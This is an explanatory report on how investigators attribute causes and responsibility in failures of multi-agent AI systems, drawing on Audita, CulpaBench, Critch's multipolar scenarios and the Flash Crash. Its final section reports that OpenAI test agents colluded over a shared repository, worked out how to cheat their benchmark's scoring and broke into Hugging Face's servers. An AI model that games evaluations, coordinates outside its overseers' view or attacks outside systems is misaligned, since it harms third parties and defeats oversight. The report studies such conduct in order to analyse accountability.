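### How Audita reaches a finding

Audita, the system that Du and Chen published in August 2026, can report any number of causes, including none. It works in five steps:

1. **Record.** Each agent signs its messages. A message lists the earlier messages it acts on and the change in the world it is meant to bring about. The system seals the messages at regular intervals, and the operator, the vendors, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same cryptographic fingerprint of the record.
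2. **Trace back.** Starting from the harm, the program follows the citations backwards and collects every message that led to it. It adds a variable for each required action that nobody took.
3. **Check the effects.** The program checks whether each command's intended effect happened and contributed to the harm. It discards commands that fail this check.
4. **Grade.** It searches the remaining commands and omissions for minimal causes, and grades each agent by the size of the cause and its witness set.
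5. **Replay.** It reruns the incident with each proposed cause changed. It reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a margin set in advance.

On the original evening, M would get a degree of responsibility of 1, and A and B would get 1/2 each. Audita then finds an agent culpable only if it also breached a registered duty. If A had just passed on a planner's order unchanged, the finding would list A as a relay.

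Du and Chen prove that if adding a command or omission can never prevent the harm, an action belongs to a minimal cause exactly when it passes the NESS test. Under that condition, a lawyer applying the test and a programmer searching for minimal causes would identify the same contributors.

When messages are missing, Audita reports a range. If someone had deleted B's command from the record, A's degree would be between 1/2 and 1, because A might have been the only agent to overload its line.

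The effect check matters most on the evening of the blocked backup. It removes B's command before grading, so A's command gets a degree of 1 instead of the 1/2 that the formula alone gives. But when the replay removes A's command, B's gets through, so Audita would withhold a correct finding about A unless the replay also holds B's line in its recorded state.

### When a replay counts as confirmation

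Audita can replay an incident exactly only if the operator runs the models locally. On a provider's servers, it compares repeated replays with and without the change. With n replays of each kind and 95% confidence, the frequency of the harm must fall by the chosen margin plus

2 × √(ln 80 / 2n)

which is about 30 percentage points for 100 replays and 9 for 1,000. This protects agents from false accusations, but after 100 replays Audita would usually fail to report a change that lowers the risk by 20 points.

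Even when investigators control the system, a replay may look exact but differ from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of a test environment in which a tool failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot matched one another in all 24 states tested. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when it failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not record the current position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference.

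None of those differences changed the final score, so checking only outcomes would have missed them. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such errors would affect real agents. Still, an investigator should first replay the incident unchanged and compare the result with the record, not just with other replays.

### A team in which almost every failure was joint

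Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models solving GSM8K math problems. The team had a planner, three solvers working in parallel, an aggregator that had to combine their answers by a declared rule, and a verifier. The researchers planted faults and generated three sets of 480 cases, one for development and two for testing.

They expected few of the failures that began with a single fault to have joint causes. Instead, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes of 56 of 57 failures in one set, 43 of 47 in another and 39 of 41 in the third. The paper gives the range as 95% to 98%, but 43 of 47 is 91%. Across the three sets, the share is 138 of 145, or 95%.

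The number of joint failures depends partly on how the team works. If the aggregator's rule is to take the majority answer, one wrong solver can't spoil the result unless the aggregator also breaks the rule. A failure that begins with one solver therefore nearly always requires both errors. A team without such an aggregator might have far fewer joint failures.

Weaker evidence suggests that omissions are common elsewhere. In 58.7% of the Who&When traces, a verifier or coordinating agent stayed silent through the decisive error, and the benchmark doesn't label that agent as the culprit. Du and Chen inferred these agents' duty to speak up from their roles, and couldn't rerun the traces to find out whether speaking up would have helped.

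To compare methods, they measured the distance between the responsibility each method reported and the responsibility their own definition assigned. Their figures for simulated accidents are consistent with a scale on which each set of degrees of responsibility is first scaled to add up to 1. A distance of 0 is then a perfect match, and 1 means all the responsibility went to the wrong agents.

| Method | Average error over three sets | Standard deviation |
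|---|---|---|
| Model judge that names one culprit | 0.589 | 0.017 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.020 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.020 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.042 |
| Audita, with the correct answer | 0.170 | 0.035 |
| Audita, without the correct answer | 0.159 | 0.030 |

If the live test used the same scale, a judge that names one of two equally responsible agents would get an error of 0.5. Most of the judge's 0.589 error would then come from having to name only one agent rather than from naming the wrong one. The test doesn't show how well the same model would have done if it could have named two.

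Without its duty rules, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time, because the reference answers assign responsibility only to agents that breached a duty. A method that ignores duties therefore loses points when it names a compliant agent whose action was a real cause. Audita did slightly better when it couldn't see the correct answer to the problem, because seeing it led Audita to find breaches that the reference answers don't count. In these cases, a solver followed every duty and reasoned consistently but still got the sum wrong.

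Audita's advantage over Shapley values is less certain than its advantage over the judge. The gap in error is about 0.05 to 0.06, while both methods' errors varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between sets. Shapley values did better with the smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, with an error of 0.041 compared with Audita's 0.111. Audita did better with the other two models, but the test with Llama-3.1-8B had only 25 usable failures. All of the models are open ones from 2024, and arithmetic problems have a clear right answer, unlike most real disputes.

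### Five kinds of simulated accident

Real failures don't come with known causes, so Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of accidents in a simulated facility where robots work near people. In the safety cases, the accident occurs when a robot comes within half a metre of a person. A separate program finds the right answer by rerunning the simulation with different commands removed. The table gives each method's average error over 300 accidents of each kind. The judge reads the whole log at once.

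| What happened | Audita | Model judge | One step at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands took effect, each enough to cause the harm | 0.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| The same two commands, but a lock stopped the second from taking effect | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A halt stopped one command, and a later command caused the harm | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
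| An agent never issued a required halt | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| A harmful order passed through several agents | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When either of two harmful commands was enough to cause the accident, changing one step at a time cleared both agents that had issued them, because removing either command alone did not prevent the accident. The method instead assigned all the responsibility to agents that had followed their duties, because removing such an agent's contribution did prevent it.

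The accidents in the first two rows have identical transcripts and differ only in the physical effect of the second command. A judge that reads only the transcript has to give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one. This is strong evidence for recording each command's effect as well as its text. It is weaker evidence for Audita's grading, because the judge might have told the two cases apart if it had seen whether the lock was on.

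In the third kind of accident, a halt stopped the earlier command and would have done so even if nobody had sent the later one. The later command is therefore a but-for cause, and changing one step at a time finds it without error. The blocked backup on the grid is harder because A's command itself blocked B's, so the but-for test fails. The five kinds of accident don't include such a case.

Du and Chen based CulpaBench on 42 public records of robot accidents. Eleven involved a missing safeguard, such as a lock that nobody applied or an absent supervisor, and seven involved a machine that started unexpectedly during maintenance. None involved two causes that were each enough to cause the accident. That case comes from the legal and philosophical literature, so the records don't show how often it occurs in robot accidents.

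Audita's error of 0.000 shows that it applies its definition of responsibility correctly to these accidents. The program that produces the right answers shares no code with Audita but uses the same definition, so the perfect score doesn't show that a court, or anyone who rejects the definition, should accept the result. The scoring also makes the degrees of responsibility add up to 1, so it can't distinguish two agents that were each fully decisive from two whose actions were each enough on their own.

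### Accidents without a culprit

In another 300 simulated accidents, an outside event caused the harm and no agent contributed. Audita named no agent in any of them. A statistical detector that picks the most unusual message named an agent every time, because one message is always the most unusual. The model judges also named an agent in every run, with all three formats used on Who&When, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

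Audita could hardly have failed this test, because no chain of citations led from a command to the harm, which left it no candidates to grade. The judges' result is more informative, because it shows that a model may invent a culprit even when it can answer "NONE". But the judges were older open models, and newer ones might do better.

Other evidence suggests that what a judge reads affects how readily it accuses. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which six agents, from the certification of raw materials to delivery at a shop, each filed a report. An auditor model then read the reports and looked for the source of any defect. In 7,996 runs with no defect and no alarm, it accused nobody. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with one model playing the agents and in 62.6% with another. Unlike the judges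 on CulpaBench, this auditor had no harm to explain, which may be why it accused nobody in the runs without an alarm.

The auditor mostly repeated the agents' suspicions. When no agent had suggested a defect's true origin, the auditor found it in only 4.1% of runs using the reports written by one model's agents, but in 60.3% using the underlying documents. Arslan then deleted the clause naming the suspected step from each report and left the agents' observations in place. Accuracy in those runs rose to 45.2%, but in runs where an agent had suggested the right origin, it fell from 70.5% to 55.7%. At these rates, deleting the suspicions improves overall accuracy if the agents miss the true origin more than about a quarter of the time.

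*HANSARD* is stricter and excludes an agent's explanation of its own reasoning from the causal analysis. If A reports that B caused the blackout, the investigator may keep that statement on file but can't treat it as a link between B's action and the harm.

A model judge can also blame the wrong agent because the right one isn't on its list of candidates. In another simulated accident, a robot strikes a worker during maintenance because nobody issued the required halt before the worker entered. Every command that was issued complied with the agents' duties, so the missing halt was the only breach. In 74 such accidents, Audita identified only the agent that should have issued the halt. The method of changing one step at a time always picked out the agent that had moved the robot. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the agent that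 should have issued the halt. An operator who uses a model judge should therefore list every agent that had a duty to act, whether or not it appears in the log.

An agent that fulfilled all its duties can also cause harm through an honest mistake. Audita reports such an agent as involved but not culpable. Du and Chen prove that where honest mistakes are possible, no test based only on the record can both clear every agent that fulfilled its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. To catch them all, the auditor would have to know the right answer to the agent's task. So a finding that nobody was culpable doesn't mean no agent caused the accident.

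### Who decides what counts as a breach

The agents' registered duties can determine whether an agent is found culpable. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. For example, if the monitor must cut the load when a line exceeds its limit, its silence is a breach, but the same silence may be acceptable if the monitor is allowed to wait five minutes for a human to decide first.

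If nobody had registered a duty for the monitor, Audita would have no variable for its silence, and the monitor would not be listed as a cause or as a culpable agent. Whoever writes the list of duties therefore partly controls which omissions an investigator can find. A report should include the list and show how the finding changes under other reasonable duties.

The method also relies on a complete record. In one test, Du and Chen let 31% of the coordination between agents happen outside the recorded channel. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it never assigned an agent too much in 1,200 simulated incidents. In a real fleet, the investigator wouldn't know how much coordination went unrecorded. Participants can also deliberately distort such findings, so a degree of responsibility isn't proof of guilt.

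Large incidents are also a problem because the search time roughly doubles with each additional candidate. The search took 0.92 seconds with 8 candidates and 62 seconds with 14. If the doubling continues, 30 candidates would take about 47 days. The effect check helps by discarding commands that did not take effect before the search starts, but dozens may remain in a large accident.

Audita's advantage disappears without replay and signed messages. On the static logs of Who&When, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the three judge formats run with the same model. Operators therefore can't expect such a system to work on their ordinary logs if they buy it after an accident.

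### A number for joint causation

Shapley values don't tell an investigator whether either of two actions would have been enough to cause the harm or whether both were needed. A and B get 1/2 each in both cases. *HANSARD* therefore pairs the Shapley values with a second number, the synergy residual:

residual = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each agent alone) / effect of removing all agents

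The effect of a group of agents is how much the probability of the harm falls when the investigator suppresses them and reruns the incident. Leaving the monitor aside, suppressing both A and B on the original evening prevents the blackout, but suppressing only one doesn't. Their joint effect is 1 and their individual effects are 0, so the residual is (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1. In a chain of three agents where suppressing any one would have prevented the harm, each individual effect is 1, so the residual is (1 − 3)/1 = −2.

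| Incident | Effect of removing each agent alone | Residual | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B act, either is enough | 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A and B act, both are needed | 1, 1 | −1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Chain of three decisive agents | 1, 1, 1 | −2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| One of three agents caused the harm alone | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| C is needed, together with either A or B | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
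| Lightning | 0 for every agent | not applicable | 0 for every agent |

A residual near 1 means that the agents together caused the harm, but removing any one of them would have made no difference. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, because engineers often add backup agents for reliability, and if a backup shares the main agent's fault, the residual will also be 1.

Values near 0 are harder to interpret because the residual is 0 both when one agent caused the harm alone and when C was needed together with either A or B. *HANSARD* says that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in such mixed cases. The paper presents a design, with no working system or experiment, so there is no evidence yet of how often it would help an investigator.

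Like Shapley values calculated by suppressing agents, the residual does not detect omissions. With the monitor, M, included, the residual on the original evening is still 1, even though a halt by M alone would have saved the grid. Suppose that on another evening lightning damaged a line and a prompt halt could have prevented the blackout. Removing all the agents would not prevent it, so the residual would not apply, just as in an accident that no agent could have prevented. The investigator can tell the omission from the unpreventable accident by supplying the missing halt instead of removing the monitor. M then has an effect of 1 on both evenings, and the residual is 0.

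Even then, failing to find a cause doesn't prove that there was none. *HANSARD* requires investigators to report how far they searched, for example "no cause found with up to three actions held fixed", and forbids them from treating that result as clearing anyone. Audita clears an agent if none of its commands had an effect that reached the harm. This is a stronger claim, and it is only as reliable as the record of those effects.

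## Can the cause lie in how the system is arranged and not in any agent?

Examining what each agent did or failed to do can miss the cause if other agents would have done the same. Suppose twenty companies each run an agent on the grid, and customers switch to whichever company delivers the most power. Any agent that respects its line's limit loses customers to one that doesn't. If an investigator replaces one agent with a cautious one, another agent takes over its load and the grid still goes down. She might have to replace all twenty agents to prevent the blackout this way.

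### Processes that carry on whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when one participant is disrupted, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than keeping one member away.

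His main example is an invented story about human extinction, which he calls the production web. Companies start using software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies stop using banks and trade more and more with one another, too quickly for governments to follow. Eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In a second version, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, the banks instead automate themselves to keep up. All three versions end the same way because faster producers outcompete slower ones.

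Critch tells another pair of stories about two countries that threaten to destroy each other if attacked. In one, a machine retaliates automatically when it detects an attack, and in the other, it alerts people who have orders to retaliate. A false alarm starts the same war in both stories. Better detectors would reduce the danger, and so would ending the mutual threats. Critch counts both the unreliable detectors and the threats as causes.

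He also accepts that an investigator could explain the production web as the combined result of many agents' actions. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different repairs, either making every agent care about human survival or reducing the competitive pressure. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, adds that roles such as producer and consumer explain such processes better than the particular agents that fill them.

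In the discussion of the post, critics objected that the stories describe ordinary failures of individual AI systems. They argued that if a company's management software served its shareholders faithfully, it would warn them that the company was destroying their food supply. Critch replied that the board might have told the software to stop consulting it, because consultation slowed the company down and rival companies had already stopped doing it. Every board would want the others to slow down, but none could risk doing so alone. One critic answered that software that drifts from its owners' wishes when they stop checking is a standard example of a misaligned system.

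The critics also doubted that competition is strong enough. One critic estimated that if most people invested 99% of their income and one person invested only 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a loss of only about a third. Another critic argued that only a few governments would have to agree on limits, and that they would have strong reason to do so if their own survival was at stake.

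The two sides disagree about what a preventing set must contain. If the critics are right, making each company's AI faithful to its owners would be enough to avert the disaster. If Critch is right, the owners would push even faithful systems towards the same disaster, so a preventing set would have to include a rule or agreement that binds the companies. Who is right depends on how much a company loses by being careful, which neither side measured. Critch wrote the endings of his stories himself, so they explain the idea but are not evidence that real disasters work this way.

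*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong among AI agents, takes a similar view of causes. It divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven risk factors. Several, such as network effects and selection pressures, describe how agents are connected or which ones survive. One of its case studies is pricing software at German petrol stations. Economists studying that market found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both adopted the software. A regulator who tested one station's program alone could therefore have missed the problem.

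### What a chain of events leaves out

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will occasionally have accidents because of how they are arranged, however careful their operators are. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and are tightly coupled, which means that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. The same mistake by the same agent is more dangerous in a grid that fails four minutes after an overload than in one that can run overloaded for a day, because the first grid is more tightly coupled.

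The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), criticises the habit of explaining accidents as chains of events. An investigator who keeps asking what came before has to stop somewhere, and often stops at an operator's mistake. One of her examples is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. On one common account, a worker washed out pipes without inserting a disk to keep water out of a chemical tank. But the unit that should have cooled the tank was off, and two systems for neutralising escaping gas were out of service. Leveson concludes that with the plant in that state, something else would have set off an accident if the missing disk had not.

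She therefore asks which safety constraints the system had to enforce, such as keeping water away from the chemical, and why operators, managers and regulators failed to enforce them. An investigator can accept this and still count the missing disk as a but-for cause of that night's leak. Inserting the disk might have prevented the leak, but it would not have made the plant safe for the next ten years. Whether an actor was replaceable depends partly on how broadly the investigator defines the harm.

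### A load limit that binds both agents

Missing constraints are not a problem for structural causal models, because the variables don't have to be actions. Suppose the operator could have installed a load limit in the grid's software that blocks overload commands from any agent. Write C = 1 if the limit is in place. On the original evening there was no limit, so C = 0. Then

LA = A and not C

LB = B and not C

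Y = (LA or LB) and not M

The minimal preventing sets are now {C}, {M} and {A, B}. The missing limit is a but-for cause of the blackout, with a degree of responsibility of 1. As the number of agents grows, the preventing set made up of agents can become very large, while {C} still has one member.

| Agents that overload their lines | Overloads needed for a blackout | Agents to change, without the limit | Changes needed if the limit is available |
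|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |

Critch's argument is therefore a reason to include variables other than agents' actions in causal models, rather than to give up such models. A shared channel can be one of these variables, for example in an investigation of how OpenAI's agents coordinated their 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Incentives can be variables too, but they act through training. In the earlier example, where an overload earned an agent 2 units, retraining with a better monitor led to 100 blackouts in 1,000 evenings. If the operator also charges 3 units for each overload, each agent does better by holding back, whatever the other does. After retraining, only the occasional mistakes remain, and blackouts fall to about 10 in 1,000 evenings. But replaying one recorded evening with the new charge wouldn't change the outcome, because the agents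 would still follow their old policies. An investigator who only replays recordings therefore can't find out that an incentive caused the problem.

### Who chooses the variables

If a missing rule can be a cause, so can many other conditions. Any condition that belongs to every minimal sufficient set is a preventing set by itself. For example, a blackout could not have happened if nobody had built a grid, or if customers had wanted no electricity. Finding a preventing set with one member is therefore a weak result unless someone could reasonably have changed that condition.

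An investigator can also make a large preventing set look small by naming it as a single variable. Suppose C stood for "A and B both respect the limit". {C} would have only one member, but changing it would mean changing both agents. She can check for this by asking whether the limit would hold if A tried to break it. A limit in the software would hold, but one that exists only in a policy document would not, so the policy limit isn't a separate variable.

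"Competitive pressure" in the production web may have the same problem, because nobody can lower it directly. If lowering it requires thousands of companies and dozens of governments to act, the preventing set is large after all.

Which changes count as feasible also depends on who is asking. The grid's operator could have installed the load limit, but the vendor that sold agent A probably could not. A court might consider only what the defendant could have done, while a regulator might also consider new laws. The limit also has drawbacks, since it could leave a hospital without enough power on a very hot evening. A search can account for drawbacks by giving each change a weight, but someone has to choose the weights.

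The parties will disagree about those choices, because the agents' vendors gain from a model that includes the missing limit and the operator gains from one that leaves it out. An investigator should therefore report, for each condition she calls a cause, who could have changed it, when, and at what cost. The answers often lead back to a person or an organisation. If the operator had considered a load limit and rejected it as too expensive, the arrangement of the grid was the operator's decision.

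Why-Because Analysis, which the computer scientist Peter Ladkin developed with colleagues in Germany in the 1990s, treats acts and conditions alike. It has three main steps:

1. List the relevant facts, including events, lasting conditions and things that should have happened but didn't.
2. Work backwards from the accident. For each pair of facts, ask whether the second would have occurred without the first. If not, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
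3. Check whether the direct causes of each fact were together enough to produce it. If they weren't, look for what is missing.

Michael Höhl and Ladkin applied the method to a 1993 accident in Warsaw, in which an airliner ran off the end of a wet runway and hit an earth bank. They argued that the official conclusions left out necessary factors, such as the position of the bank. Engineers can move a bank, which would also help later crews that land too fast.

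The second step is a but-for test, so on the original evening neither A's overload nor B's would get an arrow. The third step reveals the gap, because the missing halt and the missing limit would not have caused a blackout on an evening without overloads. The analyst can then add a fact such as "at least one line was overloaded". The method still depends on her first list of facts, because it can't test a condition that nobody thought of.

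### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash, in which American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, is a real case with many automated actors and unusually good records. Staff from two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that account at length and adds an analysis of the trading records.

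The official account begins in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous that afternoon, and buy orders were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Mother Jones (2010) identified the company as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The program was set to sell, every minute, 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

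High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of these contracts and then began trading them back and forth among themselves. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 they were almost back where they had started.

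Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". That leaves open which factors were necessary and which were sufficient.

### The selling program

The program's rule tied its sales to trading volume, so it could sell faster as the market became more disorderly. For example, if other traders pass 10,000 contracts back and forth in one minute, the program sells about 900 more in the next, even though nobody wants to hold more of them. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this loop.

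The loop feeds itself only if each contract the program sells leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading, because 9% of 11 is roughly 1. The program's share of the volume would have been close to 9% whether it drove the volume or just followed it, so that share can't be used to tell whether the loop fed itself.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, denied that the sale was to blame. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. These figures are weak evidence, because the selling rule was designed to keep the seller's share small. A program that follows the previous minute's volume also falls behind when volume rises quickly, which reduces its share further.

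CME Group also argues, more convincingly, that the seller sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. This fits the official figures, in which the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The same rule then sold the other 40,000 without causing another collapse, so the program was not enough by itself to cause one.

The program's selling may still have been necessary for the crash. According to the official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, traders selling to reduce their holdings for longer than a few minutes or hours sold about 80,000 contracts, net of purchases, between 2:32 and 2:45. The corresponding buyers bought about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, the sellers would have sold about 45,000, fewer than the buyers bought.

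That calculation assumes that everyone else would have traded as they did, but some buyers and sellers may have traded only because prices had fallen. It still suggests that a smaller change than cancelling the sale might have been enough. If the program had stopped selling below a certain price, it would have added no selling pressure in the worst minutes. The official account doesn't establish that this would have saved the market. But a price limit changes only one rule, and it would work equally well for any other company that used the program.

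### Traders who behaved as usual

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the high-frequency traders using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little, and classed the 16 most active ones as high-frequency traders. These 16 made up about 29% of the volume on the day of the crash. For each second, they compared the change in the group's holdings with the change in price.

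As prices fell, this relationship did not differ significantly from that of the previous days. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices fell further.

The researchers' conclusions became more cautious over time. In their 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash*, they wrote that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the 2014 draft, they wrote that the traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In the final version, they claim only that the traders' trading pattern did not change, and they explicitly draw no causal conclusion from the link between the traders' holdings and prices.

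The 16 programs could still be part of the cause even though their trading pattern didn't change, because a rule that does no harm on an ordinary day can be part of a sufficient set on a day when a huge order arrives. But the result does fit Critch's description, because it means that none of the programs had to malfunction. Replacing one of them with another that traded in the same way would probably have changed little. To find out whether the group was necessary, an investigator would have to know what would have happened without all 16 and the buying they did early in the price drop, which can't be determined from the records.

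In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. The CFTC alleged that his large sell orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the following year. His plea doesn't establish that his orders were necessary for the crash. The authorities also accused him of spoofing on many days when there was no crash, so his orders were not sufficient to cause one.

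In response to the charges, CME Group (2015) said that both it and the regulators had found that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the official account, in which a sale of futures triggered the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues couldn't have detected the spoofing with their method, because they studied only completed trades. Their variables did not include cancelled orders, just as the first model of the grid did not include the load limit.

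### Five seconds without trading

Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can trigger the next. If a chain of these orders would push the E-mini outside its permitted range (then 6 index points in either direction), the exchange's software automatically pauses all trades for five seconds. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day.

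When trading resumed on 6 May, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, the high-frequency traders were still active, and the bad news from Europe had not changed. The fall ended even though nobody had corrected any of the suspected agents. This is the best evidence from the Flash Crash that changing how the system is arranged can achieve what would otherwise require changing many agents.

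This is still only one event, and nobody can rerun it without the pause. E-mini prices had dropped 5% in four and a half minutes, so bargain hunters might have come back anyway. The pause also began at the bottom, so it may have prevented a deeper crash but did not prevent this one. An earlier pause might have prevented it if the main problem was that buyers needed time to arrive. If they had stayed away because of the news, the fall would have resumed after the five-second pause.

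Whether the pause was enough also depends on the harm condition. The pause covered only the E-mini, and the prices of some individual shares and funds kept falling after it. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. One pause in one market may have been enough to limit the harm if the harm is the drop in the E-mini, but not if it is those 20,000 trades.

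CME Group therefore asked regulators to require similar pauses in the stock markets. It also wanted them to ban stub quotes, which are placeholder orders at absurd prices, such as a cent for a valuable share. When no serious buyers are left, an automatic sell order can go through at such a price. A ban would have prevented sales at a cent no matter which trader's order had started the trouble, though it would not have stopped the E-mini from falling.

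## What does the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report from that August, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The breach was serious but not a catastrophe, since the harm consisted of compromised servers and copied data. It is still a useful test of methods for finding minimal causes, because hundreds of agents reacted to one another and left long records of their reasoning.

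Much of the evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

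### From impossible tasks to a joint attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw isn't enough to break in. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but all of them installed software from the same internal repository, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents joined the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

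Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the passing answer to any task. But they assumed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Many joined the attack because they hoped to find information at Hugging Face about the scoring program. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

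| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training leave notes for one another in the repository, which grow into a message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI replaces the repository with an empty one, fixes the flaws it has found and restarts its tests |
| 8 July, by 17:00 | Agents start a new message board |
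| 8 July, about 23:00 | Another agent starts what becomes the main board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a weakness in Hugging Face's systems |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
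| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

### What the attack depended on

The harm condition here is that agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers. Nobody has rerun the incident with anything changed, so every answer in the next table is an inference from the records. The last column gives the result that would confirm each answer if researchers repeated the test several times against a replica of Hugging Face.

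| Suspected cause | But-for cause? (inferred) | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that founded the main board | probably not | Without it, agents still build a large board and attack |
| The coordinator that took over its work | probably not | Without it, agents still attack |
| One ordinary participant | almost certainly not | Without any one of them, agents still attack |
| The impossible tasks | possibly | With only solvable tasks, there is no attack |
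| The shared channel | probably | With a separate repository for each agent, there is no attack |

The founder didn't know that other agents had started a board about five hours earlier. If the founder had done nothing, that board would probably have grown instead. Agents had also built a board in May. The founder also asked the other agents for Hugging Face credentials on 9 July, which seems to have prompted the search that succeeded the next day. But according to OpenAI, agents were already asking for material from Hugging Face on 8 July, and agents in training had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

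This resembles the evening on the grid when the backup was blocked. The earlier board stayed small while the founder's board attracted the traffic. If an investigator holds the earlier board at its actual size and removes the founder's board, no large board remains. If the attack needed a large board, the founder's action is an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, even if it fails the but-for test.

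The coordinator had the same task as the founder but a larger budget, and it took over the founder's notes. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had received work from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

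Even a large share of assignments wouldn't show that the attack depended on the coordinator, because many agents were already pursuing the same projects before it assigned them. The coordinator was not one of the main organisers of the attack, and by 11 July its share of assignments had dropped to about 5%. A better measure would be how many agents changed what they were doing because of its messages and would not have received similar instructions from anyone else.

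### One participant among hundreds

One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part, but the attack went ahead. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in. Removing one of them at random would almost certainly not have prevented the attack.

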